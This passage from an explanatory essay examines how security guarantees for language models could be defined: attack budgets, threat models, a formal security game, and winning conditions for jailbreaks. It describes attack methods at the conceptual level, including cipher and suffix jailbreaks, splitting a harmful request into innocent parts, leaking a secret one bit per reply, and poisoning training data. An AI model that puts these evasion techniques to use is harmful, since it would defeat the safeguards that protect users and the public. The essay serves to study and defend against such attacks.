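How a tester combines repeated attempts also matters. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a question as successfully attacked only if all attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If an attack works half the time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%, but all ten succeed with probability only 0.1%. The 99.9% figure is the relevant one for someone who needs a harmful answer once.

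Published attack success rates also depend on the setting and on which safeguards are running. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injections never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Adding safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests run without the extra safeguards that the company uses in production, so those results apply to the model and not the full service.

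A determined attacker may still succeed against a model that blocked every attack in testing. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 500 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Many developers publish less information than this. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in June 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

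Attempts are harder to count in a long conversation, because the attacker chooses each message after reading the previous reply. A guarantee can count the whole conversation as one attempt, with a maximum length, or count each message as a separate attempt.

A limit of five attempts per account allows 500 attempts to anyone who can open 100 accounts, so the guarantee needs an assumption about how many accounts one person can get. If the guarantee is that nobody will succeed, the attempt budget *q* has to include everyone's attempts. With an *ε* of 0.00002, 10,000 people making five attempts each bring the bound *qε* to 1, and it no longer rules anything out.

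### Computing power

Cryptographers assume that the attacker's computing power is limited, because breaking a good scheme would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues don't object to this assumption, but they distinguish such schemes from defences that a cluster of graphics processors could break in 24 hours. Those defences increase the computation an attack needs without making it infeasible.

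Anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt that took someone else a month to find. Encryption doesn't have this problem, because recovering one user's key doesn't help an attacker recover another user's key. If a guarantee for a language model that thousands of people use assumes a limit on the attacker's computing power, that limit has to cover the combined effort of everyone who might publish an attack.

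### Changing the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on examples of their choice. Verma and colleagues list several published attacks that remove safety training this way. A guarantee that the model will refuse certain requests can hold against this attacker only if it limits how much the attacker may change the model.

A privacy guarantee can hold against an attacker who retrains the model. VaultGemma's guarantee holds after any amount of retraining, because no calculation that starts from the trained model can reveal more about a training sequence than differential privacy allows.

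An attacker may also influence a model before its release by planting text on websites that the developer will use for training. Villa and colleagues give the example of putting bomb-making instructions into many copies of a Swiss recipe, so that the model later gives those instructions when asked for the dish. A proof needs a limit on how much of the training data the attacker can alter, and some certificates cover a stated amount.

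Which powers are realistic depends largely on who runs the model:

| Power | Model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model on the attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|
| See the weights | Only after a theft or leak | Yes |
| See token probabilities | If the service returns them | Yes |
| Know the defence's random choices | If they leak or stay fixed | Yes, and can set them |
| Make unlimited attempts | Not if limits work across accounts | Yes |
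| Remove the filters | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | If the developer sells this as a service | Yes |
| Plant text in the training data | Yes, before training | Yes, before training |

When a company runs an open-weight model for its customers, outsiders can study the weights and practise attacks on their own copy as much as they like, but they can't retrain the company's copy or switch off its filters. A guarantee for that service could therefore assume an attacker who sees the entire model but controls only the text they send.

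### Villa and colleagues' security game

Villa and colleagues combine most of these powers in one security game. The person making the claim switches on a flag for each power the attacker has. The game then runs as follows:

1. The developer trains the model in one or more rounds. At the start of each round, an algorithm selects training data from a "source", which stands for all existing data.
2. The attacker proposes replacement data. If the flag *inject_learn* is on for that round, the developer trains on the replacement, and otherwise on the original. A separate flag, *see_model*, lets the attacker inspect the model as it stands between rounds.
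3. After training, *see_model* can also give the attacker the finished model. If *black_box* is on, the attacker may send it queries and read the answers.
4. The attacker submits a final prompt and a context. The context is the other material the model reads, such as a system prompt or the output of a tool. If *inject_infer* is off, the game replaces the context with an empty one.
5. The model produces a result. A validity predicate, *φ*, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. If it is, the attacker loses.
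6. A second predicate, *ψ*, examines the record of the game and cancels trivial wins. If *ψ* finds nothing trivial, the attacker wins.

The flags make the threat model explicit, so claims with different threat models are easy to tell apart. Villa and colleagues accept that nobody can program *φ*, which makes the winning condition a problem. The game also has gaps in how it treats the attacker.

The security game sets no limit on queries and counts only the final result. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, even when the prompt is repeated. An attacker with black-box access could make 500 queries and almost certainly obtain a harmful answer, but their chance of winning the game would still be 1%, because only the final prompt counts. To cover jailbreaks, the game should count a harmful answer to any query as a win and set a maximum number of queries.

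The game also doesn't quite cover a third-party attacker. The attacker always chooses the user's prompt, and the context is either entirely the attacker's or empty. No combination of flags represents an honest user's request and an honest system prompt with one malicious email. Someone could build the system prompt into the model's side of the game, but the honest request would need a new rule.

The exclusion of trivial wins is harder to repair. If the attacker can't change the training data, *ψ* never cancels a win. If the attacker can, *ψ* has to cancel cases like the model trained to say that elephants fly. The poisoned Swiss recipe has the same structure, since the attacker trains the model to give a certain answer and then asks for it, but it is a serious attack. Villa and colleagues don't give a rule that separates the two cases. If *ψ* cancelled both, the model would count as secure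 against the attack the definition was supposed to cover.

### Would a model with a known jailbreak count as secure?

Villa and colleagues subtract a baseline from the attacker's success rate, as cryptographers do. They call a system *p*-complete if, for every efficient algorithm *B* that chooses a prompt and context without seeing the model, the result is valid with probability at least *p*. The advantage is then:

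> Advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*)

A system is *ε*-secure if no efficient attacker with the stated powers has an advantage above *ε*.

*B* is meant to represent use without an attack, but the definition allows *B* to be any efficient algorithm, including one that prints a jailbreak copied from a public website. Suppose the jailbreak works 95% of the time. Then *p* is at most 0.05, and the baseline 1 − *p* is at least 0.95. An attacker can't win more than 100% of the time, so no attacker's advantage can exceed 0.05, and the model counts as 0.05-secure because it is so easy to break. If the jailbreak always worked, the model would be perfectly secure under this definition.

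The baseline removes even more when there is a single released model. Suppose training always produces the same model and the attacker can't alter the data. For any prompt that an attacker with full access might find, there is an algorithm *B* with that prompt written into it, even if nobody knows the prompt. *B* therefore fails at least as often as any attacker succeeds. If *p* is set to the model's exact completeness, no attacker has a positive advantage, however vulnerable the model is.

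Encryption avoids both problems. Its baseline of 1/2 comes from a coin flip, so a bad scheme can't raise it. The challenger also picks a new key for every game, so an attacker can't have the right key built in beforehand.

Villa and colleagues can reply that a system should be complete as well as secure, and a model with a public jailbreak isn't complete for any high value of *p*. That is a reasonable defence of the two definitions together. If *p* is 0.99 and *ε* is 0.01, no attacker with the stated powers wins more than 2% of the time, which is a real guarantee. But *ε* means almost nothing without *p*, so anyone who reports *ε* has to report *p* as well. Completeness also no longer measures ordinary use, because it covers the worst prompt that an efficient algorithm could choose without seeing the model.

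Calculating the baseline from a stated collection of honest users' prompts would be simpler. If the model fails on 2% of those prompts and the public jailbreak works 95% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.93, and the model is correctly classed as insecure under the definition. Another option is to drop the baseline and bound the attacker's success rate directly.

### Combining a generator with a filter

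Villa and colleagues also analyze a system built from two parts, a generator and a filter. The generator writes a reply, and the filter reads the prompt and the reply, then accepts or rejects the reply. If the filter rejects it, the user receives an empty reply. Each part has its own validity predicate. For example, the generator's might require replies to be useful, and the filter's might require it to accept only harmless ones. They prove that if both parts are complete and secure, the combination is complete and secure for the two requirements together.

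The proof is a reduction. Given an attacker who beats the combination, one can construct an attacker against the generator alone by training a copy of the filter and simulating the rest of the game. The same method, with the roles exchanged, gives an attacker against the filter. Villa and colleagues then argue that whenever the combination fails, at least one part has failed, so the probabilities add up. With subscripts *G* for the generator and *F* for the filter:

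> Pr[attacker beats the combination] ≤ (1 − *p*<sub>G</sub> + *ε*<sub>G</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>F</sub> + *ε*<sub>F</sub>)

If *p*<sub>G</sub> is 0.99, *p*<sub>F</sub> is 0.98 and both values of *ε* are 0.01, the attacker succeeds at most 5% of the time. By the same argument, the completeness of the combination is at least *p*<sub>G</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 1, which is 0.97 here.

The argument omits a case. Suppose a user asks how to remove a stain, and the generator recommends a mixture that works but gives off poisonous gas. The generator has met its requirement because the reply is useful, and the filter correctly rejects the reply. The user gets a useless empty reply, so the combination has failed even though neither part has. If this happened with every prompt, both parts would have a completeness of 1, but the combination would have a completeness of 0 instead of the 1 implied by the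 theorem.

The theorem holds if an empty reply always counts as valid, but then it no longer guarantees that the system is useful, so someone has to measure usefulness separately. The theorem is still valuable for security, because a harmful reply can reach the user only if the filter wrongly accepts it, even if the attacker has completely jailbroken the generator.

This makes the guarantee depend entirely on the filter. An attacker who controls the generator may be able to choose the text the filter reads, so the filter's bound has to hold for any reply, including one written to evade it. Villa and colleagues suggest that such a filter may have to be about as complex as the generator it checks.

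## When has the attacker won?

The winning condition is the hardest of the six blanks to fill. The attacker in a jailbreak wins by getting harmful output, and no program decides exactly which outputs are harmful. The security game that Villa and colleagues propose leaves this decision to a predicate that nobody can write. The encryption game avoids this problem because its attacker wins by guessing a coin flip, and a program can check the guess by comparing two bits.

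In research on image classifiers, the attacker makes a small change to a picture and wins if the classifier then mislabels it. A computer can check both the size of the change and the label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are much harder to define. They give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage. The reply contains harmful text, but the user already had it, so it is unclear whether the attacker has won.

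Researchers have used or proposed several winning conditions:

| The attacker wins if | Who checks | What the check misses | Can a theorem use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply opens with compliance, such as "Sure" | A text search | Whether any help follows | Yes, but the result has little to do with harm |
| The reply gives real help with a harmful task | Experts, or someone who tries the instructions | Little, but nobody can check every reply | No |
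| A judge model labels the reply harmful | Another language model | Harmful replies that the judge passes | Yes, for a fixed judge |
| One prompt works across a set of forbidden questions | A judge or expert for each answer, then a count | Prompts that get only a few harmful answers | Only if it can use the check on each answer |
| A named secret appears in the reply | A text search | The same secret in code | Yes |
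| An agent makes an unauthorised tool call | Ordinary code with a list of rules | Harmful text, and harm done through permitted calls | Yes |

### Compliance and real help

Early jailbreak tests searched replies for set phrases. The GCG attack adds a string of tokens to a request, chosen to make an opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" more likely. A program can detect that opening without error, so a theorem could bound its probability. But a reply can open with "Sure" and continue with nonsense, and a developer could reduce the probability to zero by deleting the phrase from every reply. Many later tests count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, which has a similar weakness.

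In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often jailbroken answers are correct. Few people can check an answer about building a bomb, so they used biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse these subjects, then jailbroke them. In another version, they relied on a model's existing safety training and reworded mathematics questions to be about bombs or drug trafficking so that the model would refuse them.

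Let *B* be the share of questions a model gets right before anyone makes it refuse them. Let *J* be the share it gets right when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers. Then:

> Jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*)/*B*

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school maths problems. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the first one complies. Only about 8% of the answers it obtained were right, a relative drop in accuracy of 91%. Other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, including one that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack gets an answer and how much it reduces accuracy. A test that counts non-refusals could therefore rank a nearly useless attack above a dangerous one.

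The tax could give a developer some protection even when a jailbreak succeeds. Nikolić and colleagues found that it was about as high for a 405-billion-parameter model as for an 8-billion-parameter one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a different pattern in newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak and question set, they tried ten prompting strategies and kept the best score, as an attacker would.

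On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't. The two studies used different attacks, and keeping the best of ten scores lowers the measured loss, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to all five Claude models, so the method doesn't explain the difference between Haiku and Opus.

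The strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a string to put in front of the question. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers Anthropic had deployed, and reduced the guarded models' accuracy by less than 5%. They conclude that a developer arguing that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

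The loss still varied by task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. All the accuracy tests used harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the loss would be similar on harmful ones.

People care about whether the model's answer really helps the attacker, but that can't be the winning condition in a theorem. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a request for weapon-making instructions has no answer key, and even an expert may be unable to tell whether the instructions would work without trying them.

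### When another model is the judge

For open-ended questions, testers usually ask another language model whether the reply is harmful. This gives the theorem a precise event, but the event is now the judge's verdict. The connection to harm is:

> Pr[harmful reply] ≤ Pr[judge flags the reply] + Pr[reply is harmful and judge doesn't flag it]

A proof about the judge's verdict bounds only the first term. The second term is the judge's error, and nobody can prove a bound on it without a definition of "harmful" that doesn't depend on the judge. This error can be large even when the first term is zero. Suppose a service withholds every reply that the judge flags as harmful. It is then provable that no user will receive a flagged reply, but the service might still send harmful replies that the judge misses. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem in tests, where a defence can score almost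 perfectly because its filter resembles the judge.

An error rate measured on a test set doesn't supply the missing bound, because an attacker can look for the kind of reply the judge misses, such as one in a cipher it can't read. False alarms do less damage to a guarantee because they raise the first term, which makes the bound looser than necessary but still valid.

The theorem also has to specify the exact version of the judge. Many testers use commercial models as judges, and according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), these may change over time, which makes results hard to compare.

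### One prompt for many questions

Anthropic's tests of its safety filters used a stricter winning condition. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and obtains highly detailed, specific harmful information. The concern was that non-experts could make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Non-experts can't tell whether an answer is right, so they need a reliable source, and they need help with most of the steps, in more detail than general knowledge provides.

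Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. To grade the replies, they collected answers from a model without safety training and listed the key points for each question. A judge model counted how many of these points appeared in the jailbroken reply. A reply passed if it scored at least half of the unrestricted model's average.

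Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of the unrestricted model's answer. No report answered all ten questions, but nine answered at least seven, so the attackers won nine times if seven answers are enough and never if they needed all ten. If answers had needed detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report would have answered more than five. Answering nine of the ten questions would presumably satisfy the definition, which refers to "the vast majority" of queries, but the test required all ten.

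One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the filter, but in a guarantee for the whole service it should count as a win for the attacker, since the text reached the user.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful participants in the test had mainly exploited the grading rather than the filters. Some reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, for example by asking about a protein instead of naming a toxin. Others got very long replies, whose length earned them points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these replies were much less useful than their scores suggest, but acknowledge that the grading could also have underrated some replies.

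Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which partial success matters less. They assume a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer for each step of a weapons project, because the best participant got such answers to six of the ten questions. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step project is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

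The model is presented as illustrative, and its independence assumption is doubtful, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one step is likely to help with the next. If success on one step guaranteed success on all the others, the chance of completing every step would stay at 60% however many there were. Willison's objection also applies to any harm that takes only one answer.

Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that two had not. It called the other case borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the prompt for some other questions. Four attackers therefore won if detailed answers to all eight questions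 are enough. If the jailbreak must also be universal, one won, or two counting the borderline case. A theorem about universal jailbreaks would have to specify how much the prompt may change from one question to the next.

The automatic grader in this test refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, which measures the grader's consistency but not its accuracy.

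*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports later tests that also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answer more than five of eight questions at half detail. Testers found 13 of these in the first-generation filters, but only four answered all eight questions. An attack that answers exactly six is high-risk by this definition but isn't universal in Anthropic's tests or under FAR.AI's rule, which requires success on more than three quarters of the requests.

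The result also depended on who tested the filters. Participants in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in an intermediate version, but no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. For the final version, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak.

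### Keeping a secret

Some winning conditions require no judgement about harm. Suppose a developer puts an eight-digit password in the system prompt, and the attacker wins if the password appears in a reply. A text search can check this, and a filter that blocks every reply containing the password reduces the attacker's probability of winning to zero.

But the model could write the password backwards or in a cipher. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a filter allows only two replies. The attacker tells the model to give the first reply for a 0 and the second for a 1, then asks for the forbidden text one bit at a time. An eight-digit password would take 27 replies. The attack assumes the model can follow these instructions accurately and that no filter blocks the attacker's prompts.

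A better winning condition copies the encryption game. The developer picks the password at random, and the attacker talks to the model for as long as the rules allow, then submits a guess. An attacker who has learned nothing guesses correctly one time in 100 million, a baseline that doesn't depend on the model. This condition counts every leak that helps the attacker guess, in any form. The simplest way to prove the guarantee is to keep the password out of the model's prompt.

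This works because the attacker has no other way to learn a random password. But much of the knowledge about weapons or malware is public, and attackers start out knowing different amounts of it.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Every condition that is checked against one reply at a time can also miss an attack split across several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues' 2023 paper describes an attacker who asks for three things in separate conversations: a function that records keystrokes in a file, a function that emails a file to a remote server, and a message asking someone to download an attachment. Each has innocent uses, and a filter could reasonably allow all three. Together they make a program that steals passwords and a way to deliver it.

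An attacker who combines separate answers from a model has to know how they fit together, which limits the attack. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet gives no help in producing a particular text, because only someone who already knew the text could put the letters in order. How much the answers help therefore depends on what the attacker knew beforehand.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, accordingly measure what the attacker learns. In their experiment, a small language model played the attacker and tried to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. It broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a larger model behind a safety filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. If *p* is the probability that it gave the correct answer beforehand and *p*′ is the probability afterwards, then:

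> Leakage = *p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

When Mistral 7B played the attacker, splitting the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a version of PAIR. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. On chemistry, average leakage was 0.48 for splitting and 0.32 for the PAIR version, a difference that could be due to chance. With a Llama model as the attacker, splitting did significantly better on both subjects.

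Glukhov and colleagues then turn this measure into a security definition. Take a forbidden question, a set *A* of answers that would be dangerous to know, and a class of attackers described by their initial beliefs. A system provides (*k*, *ε*)-information censorship if, for every attacker in the class and every choice of *k* queries,

> E[ Σ<sub>*a* in *A*</sub> *p*′(*a*) × log(*p*′(*a*)/*p*(*a*)) ] ≤ *ε*

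Here *p*(*a*) and *p*′(*a*) are the attacker's belief in answer *a* before and after the queries, and E is the average over the system's random choices. Under this definition, repeating a passage that the attacker supplied leaks nothing, and harmless-looking answers count as a leak if together they reveal a dangerous one.

The paper also gives a mechanism that satisfies the definition for a single query. The system returns the model's real reply with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing query would leak *L*, setting *t* = *ε*/*L* keeps the expected leakage to at most *ε*.

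Limiting expected leakage makes the system much less useful. Suppose an attacker considers four answers equally likely, and one query would reveal the right one. The leakage is then log 4, or about 1.39. To keep the expected leakage to 0.0139, the system can return a real reply only 1% of the time. If empty replies are worthless, honest users get 1% of the usefulness they had before.

Allowing more queries makes this worse. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage limit for *k* queries is *k* times the limit for one, plus a term for dependence between the replies. Even if that term is zero, keeping the total limit to 0.0139 over 500 queries means returning a real reply only once in 50,000 queries. The definition also limits only the average leakage, so in the single-query example the attacker still has a 1% chance of learning the whole answer.

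Other mechanisms might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them. An honest user can learn at most the sum of *ε*, an allowance for how far the user's question and beliefs differ from an attacker's, and whatever permitted information the reply contains. A virologist whose questions overlap with those of someone making a biological weapon could therefore lose much more information than someone asking for a cooking recipe.

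A theorem can use this definition, but only after someone has listed the dangerous answers. Listing them is easy for a multiple-choice test. For a request to write malware, the list would have to include every text containing a working malicious program, so someone would still have to define "harmful". The developer also has to know what attackers already believe and which queries would leak the most. Nobody can calculate either for a general-purpose chatbot.

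### Unauthorised actions

An agent's actions are much easier to classify than its text. Rando and colleagues point out that a prompt injection often has a clear aim, such as making an agent send an email the user didn't ask for, and a test can check directly whether the agent sent it. They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on well-defined problems like this, though they still see value in demonstrating harmful output that nobody can measure precisely.

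Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox. The rules for this task allow the agent only to read emails, and the attacker wins if the agent sends or deletes one. As with the car dealer's price check, trusted code can do the checking. This code, called a runtime monitor, runs outside the model and compares each tool call with the rules before carrying it out, so a proof needs no judge model.

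A proof that the agent obeys rules about which calls it may make covers only what those rules forbid. A malicious email could still make the agent report that a fake invoice is genuine, and the user might pay it. If the rules let the agent email the user's accountant, an attacker might get it to include private information in one of those emails. To rule that out, the guarantee must also restrict where information may flow.

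## How does a certified radius work on text?

Researchers developed certificates in response to attacks on image classifiers. A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no change within a stated set can alter the label a classifier gives that input. Certificates are easiest to understand for images, where it is fairly clear what counts as a small change.

### Noise and norm balls

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, so each picture is a point in a space with many dimensions. The ℓ2 distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their points. A norm ball is the set of all pictures within a given distance of one picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 can turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each, which people would hardly notice.

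A norm ball contains far too many pictures to test one by one. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing the original classifier with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value.
2. Run the original classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Earlier researchers had introduced the technique, but their proofs gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote can justify. Let *p* be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If *p* is above 1/2, the certified radius is:

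> *R* = *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. The smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within that distance.

Suppose an attacker moves the picture some distance in one direction. The proof uses only the fact that the original classifier gives the winning label to a share *p* of the noisy copies around the starting point. Of all the classifiers that fit this fact, the one that loses the most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it, with the winning label on the near side and another label on the far side. For its share at the starting point to be *p*, the boundary must be *σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) ahead. If the attacker stops short of the boundary, more than half of the noisy copies still get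 the winning label. The same is true for the original classifier, since it can't do worse than this one.

The proof holds however the original classifier works, even if the attacker knows everything about it. But nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then used a lower limit for *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence. That leaves a 0.1% chance that the random copies were misleading and the stated radius is too large. The number of copies also limits how large the radius can be. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for *p* is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8*σ*.

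Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which hides more of the picture. The classifier that did best at 3.0 labeled only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the one that did best at 0.5.

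### What is different about text

Gaussian noise doesn't work directly on text because tokens are discrete. Noise can make a pixel slightly brighter, but no word is 3% of the way from "good" to "great". Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and noise can be added to those numbers, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. A smoothing method for text therefore needs another kind of randomness, such as randomly replacing, hiding or deleting words.

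Texts also vary in length, but Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ, is defined only for texts of equal length. Adding a word to the start of a review shifts every later word by one position, so the two versions differ at almost every position. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, so the added word counts as one edit.

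Neither distance measures how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" into "this medicine is safe for children" takes one edit and reverses the sentence. "Kids can take these pills without any risk" keeps the meaning but shares no words with the original. A small distance between two pictures usually means that people see the same thing in both, but a certificate for text can guarantee a mistake. If a classifier correctly labels the first sentence as reassuring and has a certificate for one edit, it must also label the version with "not" as reassuring.

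Some researchers certify only changes that should preserve the meaning, using lists of synonyms. Others allow any replacement words but only a few changes.

### Lists of synonyms

In early work, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word in a text, but only with words from a short list of similar ones. One task was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary classifier changed its label for one review when "found" was replaced with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". A typical review had 10<sup>31</sup> allowed variants, too many to test.

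Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges instead of single values. If the first number in the vector for "found" is 0.4, and the corresponding numbers for its listed substitutes lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the method carries that whole range forward. At each layer of the network, it calculates the lowest and highest possible values. If every value in the final range gives the correct label, the certificate holds for all the variants.

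Their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on the reviews. An automated search for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so its accuracy under the worst possible substitutions lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were less than 10% accurate against the same search. On unaltered reviews, the certified classifier was 81% accurate, compared with 89% for ordinary training.

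Synonyms form chains, so the simpler defence of treating all synonyms as the same word would merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their certificate therefore covers only attacks that replace each original word at most once, so the attacker can't replace a replacement.

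Interval bounds also become looser with each layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with depth and are useless for BERT, a widely used language model of the time. The paper's method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

By then, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, had applied randomized smoothing to synonyms, which works with a model of any depth. They replace every word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, classify the result, and repeat. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the set of random replacements changes only partly. Let *q*<sub>i</sub> be the smallest share of its set that word *i* has in common with any of its synonyms. Then, if the attacker may replace every word, the share of votes for any label can change by at most:

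> 1 − *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>n</sub>

If a review has 50 words with synonyms and each overlap is 0.998, the product of the overlaps is about 0.905, so no label's share can move by more than 0.095. The certificate holds if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than twice that amount, or 0.19. High overlaps make it possible to certify changes to every word in a long review.

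Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB with BERT. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under attack. Using a smaller network, they also measured a trade-off in the size of the replacement sets. Sets of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy. With sets of 1,000 words, the two figures were close because the sets overlapped heavily, but they were low, at 67.5% and 65.1%, because the random replacements garbled the reviews. Sets of 100 words did best, with 88.1% and 81.2%.

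Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the synonym list. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of reviews in their own tests but 79.74% in tests by Ye and colleagues, who drew up the lists differently. Every such certificate also covers only the substitutions on its list, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who misspells a word, adds one, or uses a synonym missing from the list.

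### Masking, step by step

The alternative is to let the attacker use any words but limit how many they change. The usual method is masking, which replaces randomly chosen tokens with a blank. The classifier labels many masked copies of the text, and its score for a label is the share of copies that get that label.

Let *β* be the probability of masking each token, with an independent random choice for each one. Suppose the attacker replaces *d* tokens without changing the length. The derivation compares the original with the attacked text:

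1. Mask the same positions in both texts. This doesn't affect either score, because each text on its own still gets properly random masks.
2. With probability *β*<sup>*d*</sup>, the masks cover all *d* changed positions. The two masked copies are then identical and get the same label.
3. With probability 1 − *β*<sup>*d*</sup>, at least one changed token stays visible. In the worst case, the original copy gets the right label and the attacked copy gets a wrong one every time this happens.
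4. The score for the right label therefore falls by at most 1 − *β*<sup>*d*</sup>.

> attacked score ≥ clean score − (1 − *β*<sup>*d*</sup>)

With two labels, the right one wins as long as its score stays above 0.5. If the clean score is 0.99 and *β* = 0.9, changing six tokens leaves a score of at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>), or about 0.52. Changing seven lowers the bound to about 0.47, so the certified radius is six.

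Certifying 20 changes at the same clean score requires *β*<sup>20</sup> to be above 0.51, so *β* must be about 0.967. The classifier has to work with about 97% of the tokens masked. The table shows how quickly the visible text disappears for a review of 231 words, the average length on IMDB, if each word counts as one token:

| Share masked | Changes certified at a clean score of 0.99 | Words left visible, on average |
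|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 116 |
| 80% | 3 | 46 |
| 90% | 6 | 23 |
| 97% | 22 | 7 |
| 99% | 66 | 2 |

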